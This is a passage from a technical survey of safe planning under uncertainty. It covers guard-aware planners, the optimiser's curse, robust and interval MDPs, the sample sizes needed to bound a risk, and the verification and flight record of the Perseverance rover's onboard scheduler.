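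Sometimes K is empty, or the vehicle starts outside it. Gu notes that when an exhaustive search finds no safe strategy, engineers can struggle to tell whether the fault lies in the sensors or in the control logic. He therefore recommends checking how much sensor error the problem can tolerate, and whether any safe solution exists, before training a policy.

### Planners that know about their guards

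Each intervention replaces the action that the planner ranked highest. If the planner does not account for the guard, the loss of reward can be much larger than the guard requires. Suppose a rover can reach its target through a narrow passage in 10 minutes or by a detour in 15, and its guard blocks the passage because the clearance is too small. A planner that does not account for the guard replans, finds that the passage is still the shorter way, and sends the same command again. The rover stays safe but never reaches its target, although the detour would have added only 5 minutes.

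The remedy is to include the guard's exact rule in the planner's model. The planner can then apply the Bellman equation to the permitted actions only, which gives the best policy the guard allows. Gu and Junges and colleagues achieve this by learning within a safe set.

The planner often cannot predict whether the guard will intervene, because that depends on what the sensors will find. It can then treat an intervention as an uncertain event. Suppose the rover can detect whether the passage is too narrow only when it gets there, and the trip takes 10 minutes if the guard allows the passage and 25 if it refuses. If the chance of refusal is 20%, trying the passage takes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 25 = 13 minutes on average, so it is worth trying. At 40%, the average rises to 16 minutes, and the rover should take the detour from the start.

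SANDO contains a rough version of this remedy. If its route planner treated every place an obstacle might reach as blocked, the drone could be inside a blocked region at the next update, with no valid starting point for a new route. The route planner instead adds a penalty to places near obstacles and along their predicted paths, which steers the drone towards areas where safe corridors are likely to be wide. Badly chosen penalties can lengthen detours or make planning fail more often, but they don't make the drone unsafe, because the later stage still enforces the strict limits.

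A planner whose model includes its guard may also come to rely on it. If the guard always brakes in time, the most rewarding policy may be to drive fast towards every obstacle and leave the braking to the guard. Suppose the guard's assumptions fail in one intervention out of 10,000. With one intervention every 1,000 hours, the vehicle has an accident every ten million hours on average. With ten interventions an hour, it has one every 1,000 hours, although the guard is as reliable as before. A team can discourage this reliance by subtracting a penalty from the planner's reward for each intervention, and can detect it by recording how often interventions occur. If they become more frequent after an update to the planner, the original safety argument should be reviewed, even if the guard has not changed.

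## Planning when the model's probabilities are uncertain, 2005–2026

A proof that a policy keeps the risk of loss below 1% assumes that the model's probabilities are correct, but people estimate them from a limited number of drives, dives or simulations. If the model contains all the right states and misplaces at most a fraction ε of the probability at each step, the probability of any event over n steps under a given policy differs between the model and the real world by at most n · ε. For example, a policy with a computed risk of 0.5% over 100 steps has a true risk of at most 1.5% if ε is 0.0001, but the true risk could be as high as 10.5% if ε is 0.001.

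This bound is often far too pessimistic, because errors in different places tend to cancel out. Optimisation makes cancelling less likely, because a planner searches for the policy with the best computed result, and a policy can look good by passing through states where the model is too optimistic.

### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average.

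Suppose a planner compares ten equally good routes, and the errors in its estimates are independent and normally distributed. The largest of the ten errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the planner overrates its chosen route by that much on average. The average is 0.85 with three routes and about 2.04 with thirty.

The curse weakens only slowly as the true differences between options grow. In a correction to that paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) gave new figures for three options after a reader found an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. The chosen option still falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 originally reported.

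*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of methods that learn by trial and error, gives an example in an MDP. From state A, going right ends the run with a reward of 0. Going left leads to state B, which offers many actions whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1, so going left is a mistake. But if a program has tried each of ten actions in B once, the best of the ten results will average about 1.44, and the program will usually go left. The Bellman equation passes the maximum value in each state back to earlier states, so overestimating one action can distort decisions long before the vehicle reaches it.

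The optimiser's curse affects safety in the same way. Suppose ten routes each have a true risk of 1.5%, and a team estimates each risk from about 920 trials, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 0.9%. A planner with a 1% cap will often accept that route, although all ten routes exceed the cap. A model checker that uses the same estimates will confirm the low estimate.

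New trials of the chosen route would expose the error, because they did not influence the choice. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates the optimizer's curse to overfitting in machine learning, where a program fits the noise in its training data and does worse on new data. Verification should therefore use some data withheld from the planner.

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is Bayesian. It pulls each estimate towards the value people expected beforehand, and pulls noisy estimates harder. If they expected a value of m with variance τ², and the estimate x has noise with variance σ², the corrected value is

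(σ² · m + τ² · x) / (σ² + τ²)

If ten routes are known to be equally good, τ is zero and the correction removes all the noise. The correction is only as accurate as the prior expectations, and a team exploring new terrain may have little basis for them.

### Planning for the worst probabilities

A robust MDP replaces each set of transition probabilities with a range of possible ones and plans for the worst of them. If U(s, a) contains all the probability distributions that the team considers plausible after action a in state s, the Bellman equation becomes

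V(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of { R(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′) · V(s′) }

where γ is the discount factor. It helps to picture a game in which the planner chooses the actions and an opponent, usually called nature, chooses the probabilities. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea to 1973 and dates its growth into an active field to the mid-2000s. One of the papers behind that growth was Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui's work of 2005 on uncertain transition probabilities.

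For the rover in the first worked example, crossing the shadowed hollow was worth 14 − 8p points, where p is the probability of a low battery, and going round was worth 12, so crossing was better at p = 0.2. If the team knows only that p lies between 0.1 and 0.3, crossing is worth 11.6 in the worst case, so the robust planner goes round.

The simplest robust model is the interval MDP, which gives each probability a lower and an upper limit. Nature's best choice is then easy to compute. Every outcome starts at its lower limit, and nature hands out the remaining probability beginning with the worst outcome. In this invented example, the lower limits add up to 71%:

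| Outcome | Value | Allowed probability | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranded | −50 | 1% to 5% | 5% |
| Low battery | 2 | 10% to 30% | 30% |
| High battery | 10 | 60% to 80% | 65% |

The remaining 29% goes first to "stranded" (4 percentage points), then to "low battery" (20) and finally to "high battery" (5). The action is worth 4.6 in this worst case. The calculation only requires sorting the outcomes by value, so solving an interval MDP takes little more work than solving an ordinary one.

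The same approach works for temporal-logic rules, where the equation gives the highest probability of satisfying the rule that a policy can guarantee under the worst-case probabilities the model allows. Kwiatkowska and colleagues list robust models among the newer kinds that model checkers can handle, and describe them as a way to represent the uncertainty in models built from data.

Robust planning also protects against the optimiser's curse. If the true probabilities lie in the set, every policy does at least as well in reality as in its worst case over the set. This holds for all policies at once, including whichever one the planner picks. Grand-Clément states that, when the set is built from data, the chosen policy achieves at least its worst-case value at least as often as such sets contain the true probabilities. In the example with ten routes, the team can add 2.58 standard errors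 to each estimated risk. All ten upper limits are then correct with at least about 95% confidence. The most attractive route has an upper limit of about 1.9%, so the planner rejects it.

### Why nature has to choose separately in each state

The robust Bellman equation allows the probabilities for each state and action to vary independently. Researchers call this assumption rectangularity, because the possible combinations of two independent ranges form a rectangle. The assumption is often false, because the same wind blows over a whole valley and the same soil lies under many cells of a map.

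Suppose a drone flies two legs in a wind that blows all day from either the north or the south. In a north wind, the risk is 5% on the first leg and 1% on the second. In a south wind, these are reversed. The total risk is about 6% either way. A planner that treats the legs as independent has to allow for a north wind on the first leg and a south wind on the second, for a total risk of nearly 10%. If the cap were 8%, it would reject the flight even though the risk stays under the cap in either wind.

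The problem becomes much harder without the assumption that nature chooses independently in each state. Grand-Clément proves that, when nature's choices in different states can be linked arbitrarily, even computing the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard. The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is also used to show that finding the best non-random policy under a cap on cost is hard. A further theorem shows that the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting state and discount factor only if the set of possible models, once it includes all mixtures of its members, allows nature to choose separately in each state.

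Nature's choices for different actions in the same state may still depend on each other. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) points out that this weaker form of independence makes the planner less cautious and the computation harder. The best policy may also have to randomise, so that nature cannot choose probabilities to counter one particular action. Other researchers look for compromises. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), for example, studies models in which the probabilities in some states are related.

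Caution can also remove the benefit of learning. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Without memory, the agent can do no better than toss a coin every time, which gives a value of about 2.4 with a discount factor of 0.9. With memory, it can toss the coin once, see the result and choose correctly from then on, which raises the value to about 4.3. If the team adds all the intermediate probabilities to the set, the problem becomes easier to solve, but in the worst case both actions now succeed half the time. The agent then has nothing to learn, and the guaranteed value drops back to 2.4.

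### The two routes with an uncertain risk

In the earlier two-route example, the best policy under a 1% cap on risk took route B (100 points, 3% risk) with probability 0.31 and route A (60 points, 0.1% risk) otherwise, which gave an expected 72.4 points.

Suppose route B's risk may really be anywhere from 2% to 6%, while the expected rewards stay the same. At 6%, the original policy has a risk of

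0.69 × 0.001 + 0.31 × 0.06 = 0.019

or 1.9%, almost twice the cap. A robust planner has to respect the cap at 6%, so it takes route B with a probability of at most 0.009 / 0.059, or about 0.15, and earns 66.1. If the risk is in fact 3%, this policy runs a total risk of only 0.54% and gives up 6.3 points for protection it did not need.

The wider the range, the more reward the planner gives up:

| What the team knows about route B's risk | Probability of taking B | Expected reward |
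|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3% | 0.31 | 72.4 |
| Between 2.5% and 3.5% | 0.26 | 70.6 |
| Between 2% and 6% | 0.15 | 66.1 |
| Nothing | 0.009 | 60.4 |

In the table, narrowing the range from 2–6% to 2.5–3.5% is worth about 4.5 points per mission. But narrowing it that far at 95% confidence by sending rovers down route B would take about 4,500 trips and lose roughly 130 rovers. Teams have to get these numbers from other sources, such as simulation, tests of single components or records of similar vehicles, each of which adds its own assumptions.

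### How many trials it takes to know a probability

The most common source of a range is a count. If an outcome occurred in a certain share of n independent trials, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this share is more than ε away from the true probability:

Pr(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2nε²)

To estimate a probability to within 0.001 with 99% confidence, a team therefore needs ln(200) / (2 × 0.001²) trials, or about 2.6 million. Halving the error takes four times as many trials.

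Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about the true probability, so it requires more trials than necessary for rare events. If the true value is near 1%, about 66,000 trials give roughly the same precision as the 2.6 million that Hoeffding's inequality requires at 99% confidence. But a model has many probabilities, and if a thousand of them each had a separate range at 99% confidence, about ten ranges would miss the true value. For all thousand to be right with 99% confidence, each needs a confidence of 99.999%, which raises Hoeffding's figure to about 6.1 million trials per probability.

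For safety, it is often enough to show that a probability is small. If the chance of loss per trial is p, the chance of n trials without a loss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Showing at 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a loss. A test plan that allows one loss needs about 47,000. At 75 minutes each, the length of the underwater mission in Loch Ness, 30,000 trials would take one vehicle more than four years of continuous running. If the software changed during that time, the earlier trials might no longer count as evidence.

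These counts apply only if the trials are independent. Suppose a team runs 30,000 test flights over 30 days, and whether a flight succeeds depends only on that day's weather. The flights then provide only as much information as 30 independent trials, which can rule out only a risk above 9.5%.

### Checking a drone against thousands of kinds of weather

A robust MDP ignores how likely each member of its set is. If the set includes a rare storm in which no policy can succeed, the planner cannot guarantee the mission, even if the drone could fly safely on most days.

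Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, ask instead on what share of days a safe policy exists. Their method has four steps:

1. Write the MDP with parameters in place of the unknown probabilities. One parameter can appear in many states, so the same wind can affect a whole valley.
2. Draw N independent samples of the parameters, for example from weather records. Each sample turns the model into an ordinary MDP.
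3. Use a model checker to find out, for each sample, whether some policy meets the specification.
4. Convert the number of samples that fail into a lower bound on the share of all days on which a policy would succeed.

If k samples fail and the team wants confidence β, the bound is the number t that solves

Σ C(N, i) · (1 − t)ⁱ · t^(N−i) = (1 − β) / N, with i running from 0 to k

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. The number of samples needed does not depend on how many states or parameters the model has, although a larger model takes longer to check each time. This is a great advantage over methods that search the space of parameters systematically.

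The bound is cautious when samples are few. With two failures in ten samples, it guarantees only 38.8% at 90% confidence. If the team fixes the specification in advance, the textbook limit for a proportion, which omits the division by N, is also valid and gives about 55%. An earlier version, *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* by Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), contained a technical error, and correcting it made the bound slightly more conservative for cases with failures.

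In the main experiment, a simulated drone carries a load across a valley with obstacles. The model has about 10,000 states and 900 parameters, which describe how the weather affects the drone in different zones and how it changes during the day. The specification requires the drone to reach its target safely with a probability of at least 90%. Badings and colleagues drew 5,000 samples for each of three assumptions about the weather, which took 9.5 minutes on average. Applying the method to failures as well as successes gave limits in both directions, each at 99.99% confidence:

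| Assumed weather | Share of days with a safe policy |
|---|---|
| All conditions equally likely | 90.6% to 94.6% |
| Wind towards the north twice as likely | 77.0% to 83.2% |
| Wind towards the west twice as likely | 76.8% to 83.1% |

The method assumes that the drone observes the day's conditions before it plans and uses a policy made for them, so the result does not verify any single policy. In the simulations, the drone flew close to one obstacle in a northbound wind and kept away from it in a westbound wind. A drone with one stored policy for all weather could do no better than these figures and would probably do worse.

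The weather distributions were also assumed rather than taken from records of a real valley. Changing the assumption moved the lower limit by almost 14 percentage points, while sampling left a gap of only four to six points between the limits. The 99.99% confidence level covers only sampling error, which is the smaller of the two uncertainties. More samples would narrow the gap between the limits but would not reduce the uncertainty about the weather distributions.

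### Narrowing the ranges during operation

A vehicle can narrow its ranges for the transition probabilities by recording what happens after each action. *Active Model Estimation in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes a method that keeps an interval around each estimated probability, recalculates it as samples arrive, and chooses actions that improve the estimates. A robust planner could then replan with the narrower intervals and recover some of the reward it had given up.

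The intervals have to be somewhat wider than those for a single experiment, because a team that computes a new 95% interval every day has far more than a 5% chance that at least one of them misses the true value. The 2020 method allows for this with a term that contains the logarithm of the number of states, actions and samples so far. A thousand times as many states adds only about 7 to this term.

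Robust planning can also prevent the learning that would make it less cautious. A rover that always goes round the hollow gathers no data on how often crossing drains its battery, so its range for p stays at 0.1 to 0.3. If the true value is 0.2, about 170 crossings would typically bring the upper limit below 0.25, where crossing becomes worthwhile. Each crossing earns at most 0.4 points less on average than going round, provided p is no higher than 0.3. A team can decide to accept that loss, but a planner that only maximises its worst case under the present range will never cross. Experimenting is much harder to justify when the unknown probability is that of losing the vehicle.

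### What no set of probabilities covers

A range of probabilities, however wide, can leave out an event that nobody put in the model. Badings and colleagues assume that every sample has the same possible transitions and differs only in their probabilities. If the model has no state for a drone with ice on its propellers, none of the 5,000 samples will include that state. Similarly, the engineers of ACAS X left approaches to parallel runways out of their model, and the resulting table gave too many alerts during those approaches.

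The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough probability that the next trial will produce a kind of event not seen before. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. If 12 kinds of fault have each occurred exactly once in 1,000 drives, the chance that the next drive will bring a new kind is about 1.2%. The estimate does not predict what the new fault will be or how much harm it will do.

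Conditions also change after the team has collected its data. Wheels wear, dust settles on solar panels, and software updates alter how a vehicle responds. Suppose 30,000 trials show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, but 1% of real missions take place in conditions the trials did not include, where the risk is 5%. Those missions alone bring the average risk to at least 5 in 10,000, five times the proven limit.

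More data does not correct an error that all of it shares. A badly calibrated sensor shifts every estimate in the same direction, so the intervals shrink around the wrong values as data accumulates. A simulator can supply 2.6 million trials overnight, but they measure the simulator's probabilities rather than the world's. Trials generated by neural networks trained to predict a vehicle's surroundings have the same limitation.

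Several vehicles can fail together, even when their estimates are nearly correct, because each wrongly assumes that the others share its view of the environment. Carr, Wongpiromsarn and Topcu, in *Quantifying Faulty Assumptions in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), study cars approaching a pedestrian crossing. In their example with one car, the best choice at a critical point is to go if the pedestrian's probability of moving is below 0.5 and to stop otherwise. Suppose two cars follow this rule when the true probability is 0.5. The front car estimates 0.52 and stops, while the rear car estimates 0.48 and drives on because it expects the front car to keep going.

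Carr and colleagues measure the effect of wrong probability estimates by letting each car plan with its own estimate, then checking the cars' combined behaviour in a model that uses the true value. In their largest test, with 187,522 states, computing the policies took 85 minutes and checking the combination took less than two minutes. They found that how much a wrong estimate affects safety depends heavily on how the cars interact, so a small error in a probability does not guarantee a small error in safety. Someone must supply the true value for the check, so it can show which errors would be dangerous but not which ones the cars are making.

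A team can watch for signs that its probability ranges are wrong. If the model allows at most 6% of drives to end in a fault, and 5 of the first 20 do, the chance of five or more faults is about 0.6% even if the true rate is 6%. The team should then stop relying on the computed guarantee and find out what has changed. This test works for faults that are frequent and harmless enough to count. If a loss should happen only once in 10,000 missions, the team may not find out that the model is wrong until the loss happens.

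## The scheduler that has run the Perseverance rover since 2023

Mars rover operators have traditionally dealt with uncertainty by adding a margin to every time and energy estimate. Their commands fixed when each activity would start, when the heaters would switch on and when the rover would sleep. If an activity ended early, the rover waited for the next start time. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, cites a case study of the Curiosity rover in which activities took on average 28% less time than estimated.

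Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, had to do more per Martian day than Curiosity, according to JPL (2024). On 5 October 2023 its operators switched to the On Board Planner, a program that runs on the rover, draws up its schedule and revises it about 16 times a day.

This planner models the rover's battery, temperatures and activities, but it does not maximise expected mission reward. Operators rank the activities instead of assigning them values, and the model uses single estimates rather than probabilities. The case is still relevant to reward-maximising planners because engineers had to decide what evidence they needed before letting a planner control a rover worth billions of dollars.

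A flexible schedule saves time partly by sharing margins between activities. Suppose a day has nine activities whose durations vary independently, each with a standard deviation of five minutes, and operators add a margin of two standard deviations to each. The nine margins add up to 90 minutes. But the standard deviation of the total is √9 × 5 = 15 minutes, so one shared margin of two standard deviations is 30 minutes. A fixed timetable can't share margins, because an activity can't start before its set time.

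### How the rover builds and adjusts its schedule

Operators send the rover a file of up to 100 activities. Each has a priority, an expected duration, a range of allowed start times and any conditions on other activities, such as taking pictures only after a drive has ended. Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover*, call the program a "priority-first non backtracking scheduler". It repeats four steps:

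1. Take the highest-priority activity that it has not yet considered.
2. Start with the activity's allowed start times, and remove any at which the activity would break a condition, drain the battery too far or draw too much power.
3. Place the activity at one of the remaining times, together with any heating it needs, and update the predictions of battery charge and other resources.
4. Go on to the next activity without reconsidering earlier choices. If no start time remains, leave the activity out.

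To limit computing time, the scheduler considers only part of the activity list at once and adds more activities as the rover completes earlier ones.

Just keeping the computer on uses more power than the rover generates, so the rover sleeps for parts of the day. The scheduler starts from the battery's present charge and adds up the predicted gains and losses. Suppose the battery gains 3 percentage points an hour while the rover sleeps and loses 5 while it works, and the current schedule takes the charge down to 46% at 15:00. Replacing two hours of sleep with a new activity lowers the charge at every later time by 16 points. If the operators' minimum is 40%, the scheduler can't place the activity before 15:00, because the charge would fall to 30%. The activity may still fit after 15:00 if the battery can reach the charge that the next day's plan requires.

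*The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes heating as by far the most complicated part of the planner. Motors and instruments have to be warm before the rover uses them, and warming them takes longer and uses more energy in colder air. Two neighbouring activities that use the same parts can share the heating. The scheduler simplifies the problem by dividing the day into intervals of 10 or 15 minutes and treating the temperature as constant within each.

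A second program, the plan controller, starts the activities. It runs about once a second and can move start times without computing a new schedule. If the rover is idle, the controller brings the next activity forward, provided its conditions are met. If a motor is colder than predicted, the controller extends the heating and delays the activity. If the delay becomes too long, the controller drops that start time and the scheduler looks for another. The scheduler also runs again when the rover wakes, when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected, and about once an hour while the rover is awake.

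### A design that is easier to verify

Perseverance's scheduler makes a single pass, whereas the planner on Deep Space 1 could undo and redo its choices and sometimes ran out of time. With 20 activities and ten possible start times for each, a search that reconsidered everything might have to examine 10²⁰ combinations, while a single pass examines at most 200 placements. Speed matters because the rover's processor runs at only 133 MHz and is shared by about 90 software tasks.

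*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports a proof that the scheduler always terminates. The proof shows that each piece of the algorithm has an input of limited size, so none can run forever. The developers also derived a formula for the number of computing steps, which grows at most with the cube of the number of activities. Doubling the number of activities therefore makes the computation at most eight times as long. Chien classes this work as "informal methods". It covers the algorithm rather than the code, and it does not show that the schedules are safe or good.

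The need for such a proof changed the way the planner handles heating. To have a motor ready at time T, the heater has to start at a time t that satisfies

t + d(t) = T

where d(t) is how long the heating takes if it starts at t. A root-finding routine solves an equation like this by making successive guesses, and it can be hard to prove how many guesses it will need. The developers replaced their routine with a table that the program reads backwards. With invented numbers:

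| Heater starts | Heating takes | Motor is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 80 minutes | 9:20 |
| 8:30 | 60 minutes | 9:30 |
| 9:00 | 45 minutes | 9:45 |

To have the motor ready by 9:30, the rover starts heating at 8:30. The scheduler looks this start time up in a table, which takes a constant amount of time and always finishes. The drawback is that the table is coarse and loses some precision. If the activity starts at 9:40, the table still gives 8:30, and the rover keeps the motor warm ten minutes longer than necessary.

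The developers rejected another improvement because of its complexity. The rover keeps working while the scheduler computes, so the scheduler may not place new activities in the next short period, called the commit window. A window longer than the computation wastes time. The team built a statistical model to predict how long each computation would take, so that the window could be adjusted to match. Chien reports that they judged the gain too small to justify the extra software and the work of verifying it, and kept a fixed window. This probably wastes little time. According to Gaines, a scheduling run took six seconds on average in the first year. If the window were 60 seconds, 16 runs a day would waste at most about 14 minutes, and the plan controller can recover some of that by bringing activities forward.

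With these simplifications, the scheduler can miss the best schedule or leave out an activity that would have fitted. Suppose the first activity on the list takes an hour and can start at any time from 10:00 to 13:00, and the second also takes an hour but must start at 10:00. If the scheduler places the first at 10:00, it has to leave out the second, although moving the first to 11:00 would make room for both. Operators who know the order of the search can prevent this by narrowing the first activity's range of start times.

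Scheduling strictly by priority can also reduce the total reward. Suppose the rover has 90 units of energy. The top activity uses all 90 and is worth 10 points, while three others use 30 each and are worth 6 points each. The scheduler picks the top activity, but a planner that maximised reward would pick the other three, for 18 points. If the scientists prefer the top activity to the other three combined, the scheduler's choice is correct and the points don't reflect their preferences. With a ranking, they don't have to assign points.

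The design also limits the harm that a bad schedule could do. The checks that already protected the rover from human mistakes, including monitors for power, battery charge and temperature, still operate beneath the planner. The planner cannot change the times set aside for communication with Earth. To perform an activity, it starts a traditional command sequence instead of operating the hardware directly. These protections act much like a runtime guard, although the developers tested them rather than proving that they cover every case.

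### Tests on Earth and trials on Mars

The team did most of its testing in spring 2022, when Perseverance had been working on Mars for over a year. It used four test environments, each more realistic and less convenient than the one before:

| Test environment | What is real | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner's software | Drafting test cases quickly |
| Workstation Testset | All the flight software | Most of the official tests, at six to eight times real speed |
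| Mission System Testbed | Flight software and flight computer | Timing and detailed heating tests |
| Vehicle System Testbed | A nearly identical rover on Earth | Complete activities, such as driving |

Parjan and Gaines report that the campaign for the first release covered 154 requirements in 32 "verification activities", each a group of related tests. The tests exposed 57 anomalies, several of the critical ones related to heating. For each anomaly, the team either repaired the software and repeated the test or chose a workaround, such as a new rule for the operators. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, give slightly different totals: 35 verification activities with 182 test cases, 139 requirements and guidance items, and 59 anomalies. The two counts probably follow different rules, since the later one has more activities but fewer requirements.

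The main test of Earth Observing-1's planner was to simulate whole missions. Reich and Chien considered this insufficient for Perseverance, because the rover is more complex and conditions vary more on Mars than in orbit. Their team mainly tested one capability at a time. It also converted plans the rover had already carried out into the new format and simulated them. One set of plans came from a fast-driving campaign on Martian days 385 to 410, and the team used it to compare the distance driven under the two methods.

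These real plans replaced formal Monte Carlo testing, which would have run many simulations under randomly varied conditions. Reich and Chien add that Monte Carlo tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing, when no record existed. Real plans contain the combinations of activities that scientists actually request. But operators wrote them for a fixed timetable with generous margins, and plans written for the new planner may be tighter. Past plans also don't provide a probability of failure for future ones.

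From May to July 2023, the operators tested basic functions of the planner on Mars three times. A final rehearsal with the rover on Earth followed in August. By the time the planner took over in October, more than 150 staff had completed a seven-session course on how to use it.

### One test, worked through

When activities can move, operators keep them in order by making one activity depend on the status of another. "Completed with success" is the strictest condition. "Finished" is also met if the other activity failed, and "finished or not scheduled" is also met if it never ran.

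One test used five activities, A to E, with a structure that the rover's driving team planned to use:

- C requires A to have completed with success and B to have finished.
- D requires C to have finished or not been scheduled.
- E requires the same of D.

The first schedule contained A, B and C. While A was running, the test engineer sent a command that made it fail. C's first condition could then never hold, so the planner was expected to drop C from the next schedule and still run D and E, which it did. If D had required C to have "finished", A's failure would also have removed D, and E if it had the same condition. D's looser condition keeps one failure from ending the day's work but still prevents D from running before C.

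Another test covered conditions that refer to a missing activity. Suppose B may run if X has not been scheduled, and X does not appear in the current plan or the last two. The specification requires the planner to treat the condition as false, so B does not run, although ordinary logic would allow it. One benefit is that a mistyped reference to another activity can't accidentally permit something.

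Parjan and Gaines list seven test cases for these dependencies, most with chains of four activities. If each activity can succeed, fail, be cut off or never run, a chain of four has 256 combinations of outcomes, not counting differences in timing. A model checker could check all 256 in a small model of the dependency rules, whereas the tests covered a few that engineers thought important.

The evidence for the planner as a whole is similarly mixed:

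| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The scheduling algorithm always terminates | Mathematical argument |
| Computing time grows slowly enough with the number of activities | Mathematical formula, then measurements |
| The code is free of certain programming errors, such as misuse of memory | Automatic code analysis and tests |
| Schedules respect limits on energy, heating and order | Tests |
| The rover stays safe with the planner in control | Tests, trials on Mars and the older protections underneath |

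Everything in the last two rows, which matter most for safety, depends on the engineers having tested the right situations.

### The flight record

By 25 September 2025 the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 Martian days, Chien reports. In that time the rover drove 17.4 kilometres and collected eight rock cores, including the "Sapphire Canyon" sample, which contains possible signs of ancient life. A later talk, Chien (2026), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, puts the totals at over 400 plans and 700 Martian days by December 2025. (The drives that NASA planned with generative AI that month concerned the choice of route, not the schedule.)

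As of September 2025, no anomaly had forced the operators back to the old method. They chose to return to it from 8 November to 1 December 2023, during solar conjunction, when the Sun lies between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact. Up to September 2025, the planner had therefore never run for a long period without any possibility of help from Earth.

Gaines counts five anomalies in the first year that involved flaws in the planner's software. The rover missed planned work in two of them. In one, the planner did not schedule an activity, partly because of the software. In the other, operators activated a plan in an unusual way, which exposed a flaw that made the rover reject the whole file. After all five anomalies, operators could use the planner again for the next plan.

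If the 384 plans are independent trials under similar conditions, they show with 95% confidence only that the rate of forced returns is below about 0.8% per plan. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 plans without a forced return, or about 15 years at the present pace. The record also reflects the whole system, including the operators and the protections beneath the planner, so it does not show how safe the planner would be alone.

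Gaines credits the planner with nearly 800 metres of extra driving in its first year, and up to 75 metres in a single drive. More precise heating also improved the measurements of SHERLOC, an instrument that works best within a certain temperature range. The first release could save energy only for later days, and about 20% of the savings was wasted because the battery had reached its charge limit. The second release lets operators add optional activities, which run on the same day if there is enough energy and time.

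In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, Chien found that 96% of these optional activities succeeded, which added about 7.7% to the other activities. Such a high rate suggests that operators could have asked for more. The rover also ends its days with more charge, so it needs fewer days just to recharge and finishes long investigations sooner. Chien considers this effect more valuable than the added activities.

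Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a paper's finding that the planner has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, write that idle time has fallen significantly. Any such percentage depends on an estimate of what the rover would have done under the old method, because each day on Mars runs under only one method. A comparison of the years before and after October 2023 would also reflect changes in terrain, season and the operators' experience. Simulating the same activities under both methods, as the engineers did for the fast-driving campaign, removes those differences, but the result then depends on the simulator.

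### Would the same approach work for expected reward?

A team could use much of the same structure for a reward-maximising planner, because the older protections, the limits on what the planner may control, the replayed plans and the gradual introduction do not depend on how the planner chooses its actions.

The choices of a planner that maximises expected reward would be harder to test. In the test with five activities, an engineer could work out by hand that the scheduler had to drop C. For a reward-maximising planner, the right answer depends on every probability and value in the model, and a schedule can obey all the rules but earn far less reward than the best one. Testers would need a separate way to confirm the answer, such as the certificates that Chatterjee and colleagues developed for MDPs.

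Perseverance's scheduler can also stop early and still return a schedule that respects the limits, at least according to its predictions, because this holds after each activity it adds. The unfinished schedule is shorter but not more dangerous. RAO*, the planner for hidden states described earlier, can return an unsafe policy if it stops before its search is complete.

The optimiser's curse is also a smaller threat to this scheduler, because the scheduler compares far fewer options and corrects its predictions with measurements throughout the day. But using up spare margin has made some plans more fragile. In Chien's example, a drive must start before a deadline. Operators used to reserve time before the drive. Now earlier activities may run long and make it miss its deadline, unless operators set a time at which the rover must cut those activities off. Chien notes that a model of the risk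 in each activity's duration could warn operators of this. But that model would need probabilities, which the present planner does not use, and someone would have to validate them.

In a 2025 talk, Chien named decision-theoretic planning, which maximises expected value, as an approach for a proposed lander on Jupiter's moon Europa. Perseverance's team could test its planner against about 500 Martian days of real operations. A Europa lander that relied on its planner from the first day would have no such record. Its engineers would have to run the Monte Carlo tests that the Perseverance team was able to drop, using probabilities for a surface where nothing has landed.

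## Learned world models and plans written by language models, 2018–2026

Engineers wrote the model inside Perseverance's planner by hand, so every number in it stands for something they chose, such as the battery's charge. It is much harder to write such a model for a robot that works from camera images among objects nobody has listed. Researchers therefore train neural networks, called world models, to predict what follows each action, and let a planner search through the predictions. A 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber made the term popular. More recently, language models have begun to write plans directly. Both approaches spare engineers much of the modelling, but they remove the written model on which most of the checks described so far depend.

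### Planning with a network's predictions

A world model usually has two parts. An encoder turns the current camera image into a list of numbers called the latent state, z. A predictor f then estimates the next latent state from the present one and an action a:

ẑₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ)

Feeding each prediction back into f gives a forecast of any length. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested planners that use such forecasts to reach a goal given as an image. One widely used planner, the cross-entropy method, works like this in their tests:

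1. Draw 300 random sequences of actions.
2. Predict where each sequence leads, and score it by how close the last predicted state is to the latent state of the goal image.
3. Keep the 30 best sequences, and draw the next 300 from a distribution fitted to them.
4. After 30 rounds, execute the mean of that distribution.

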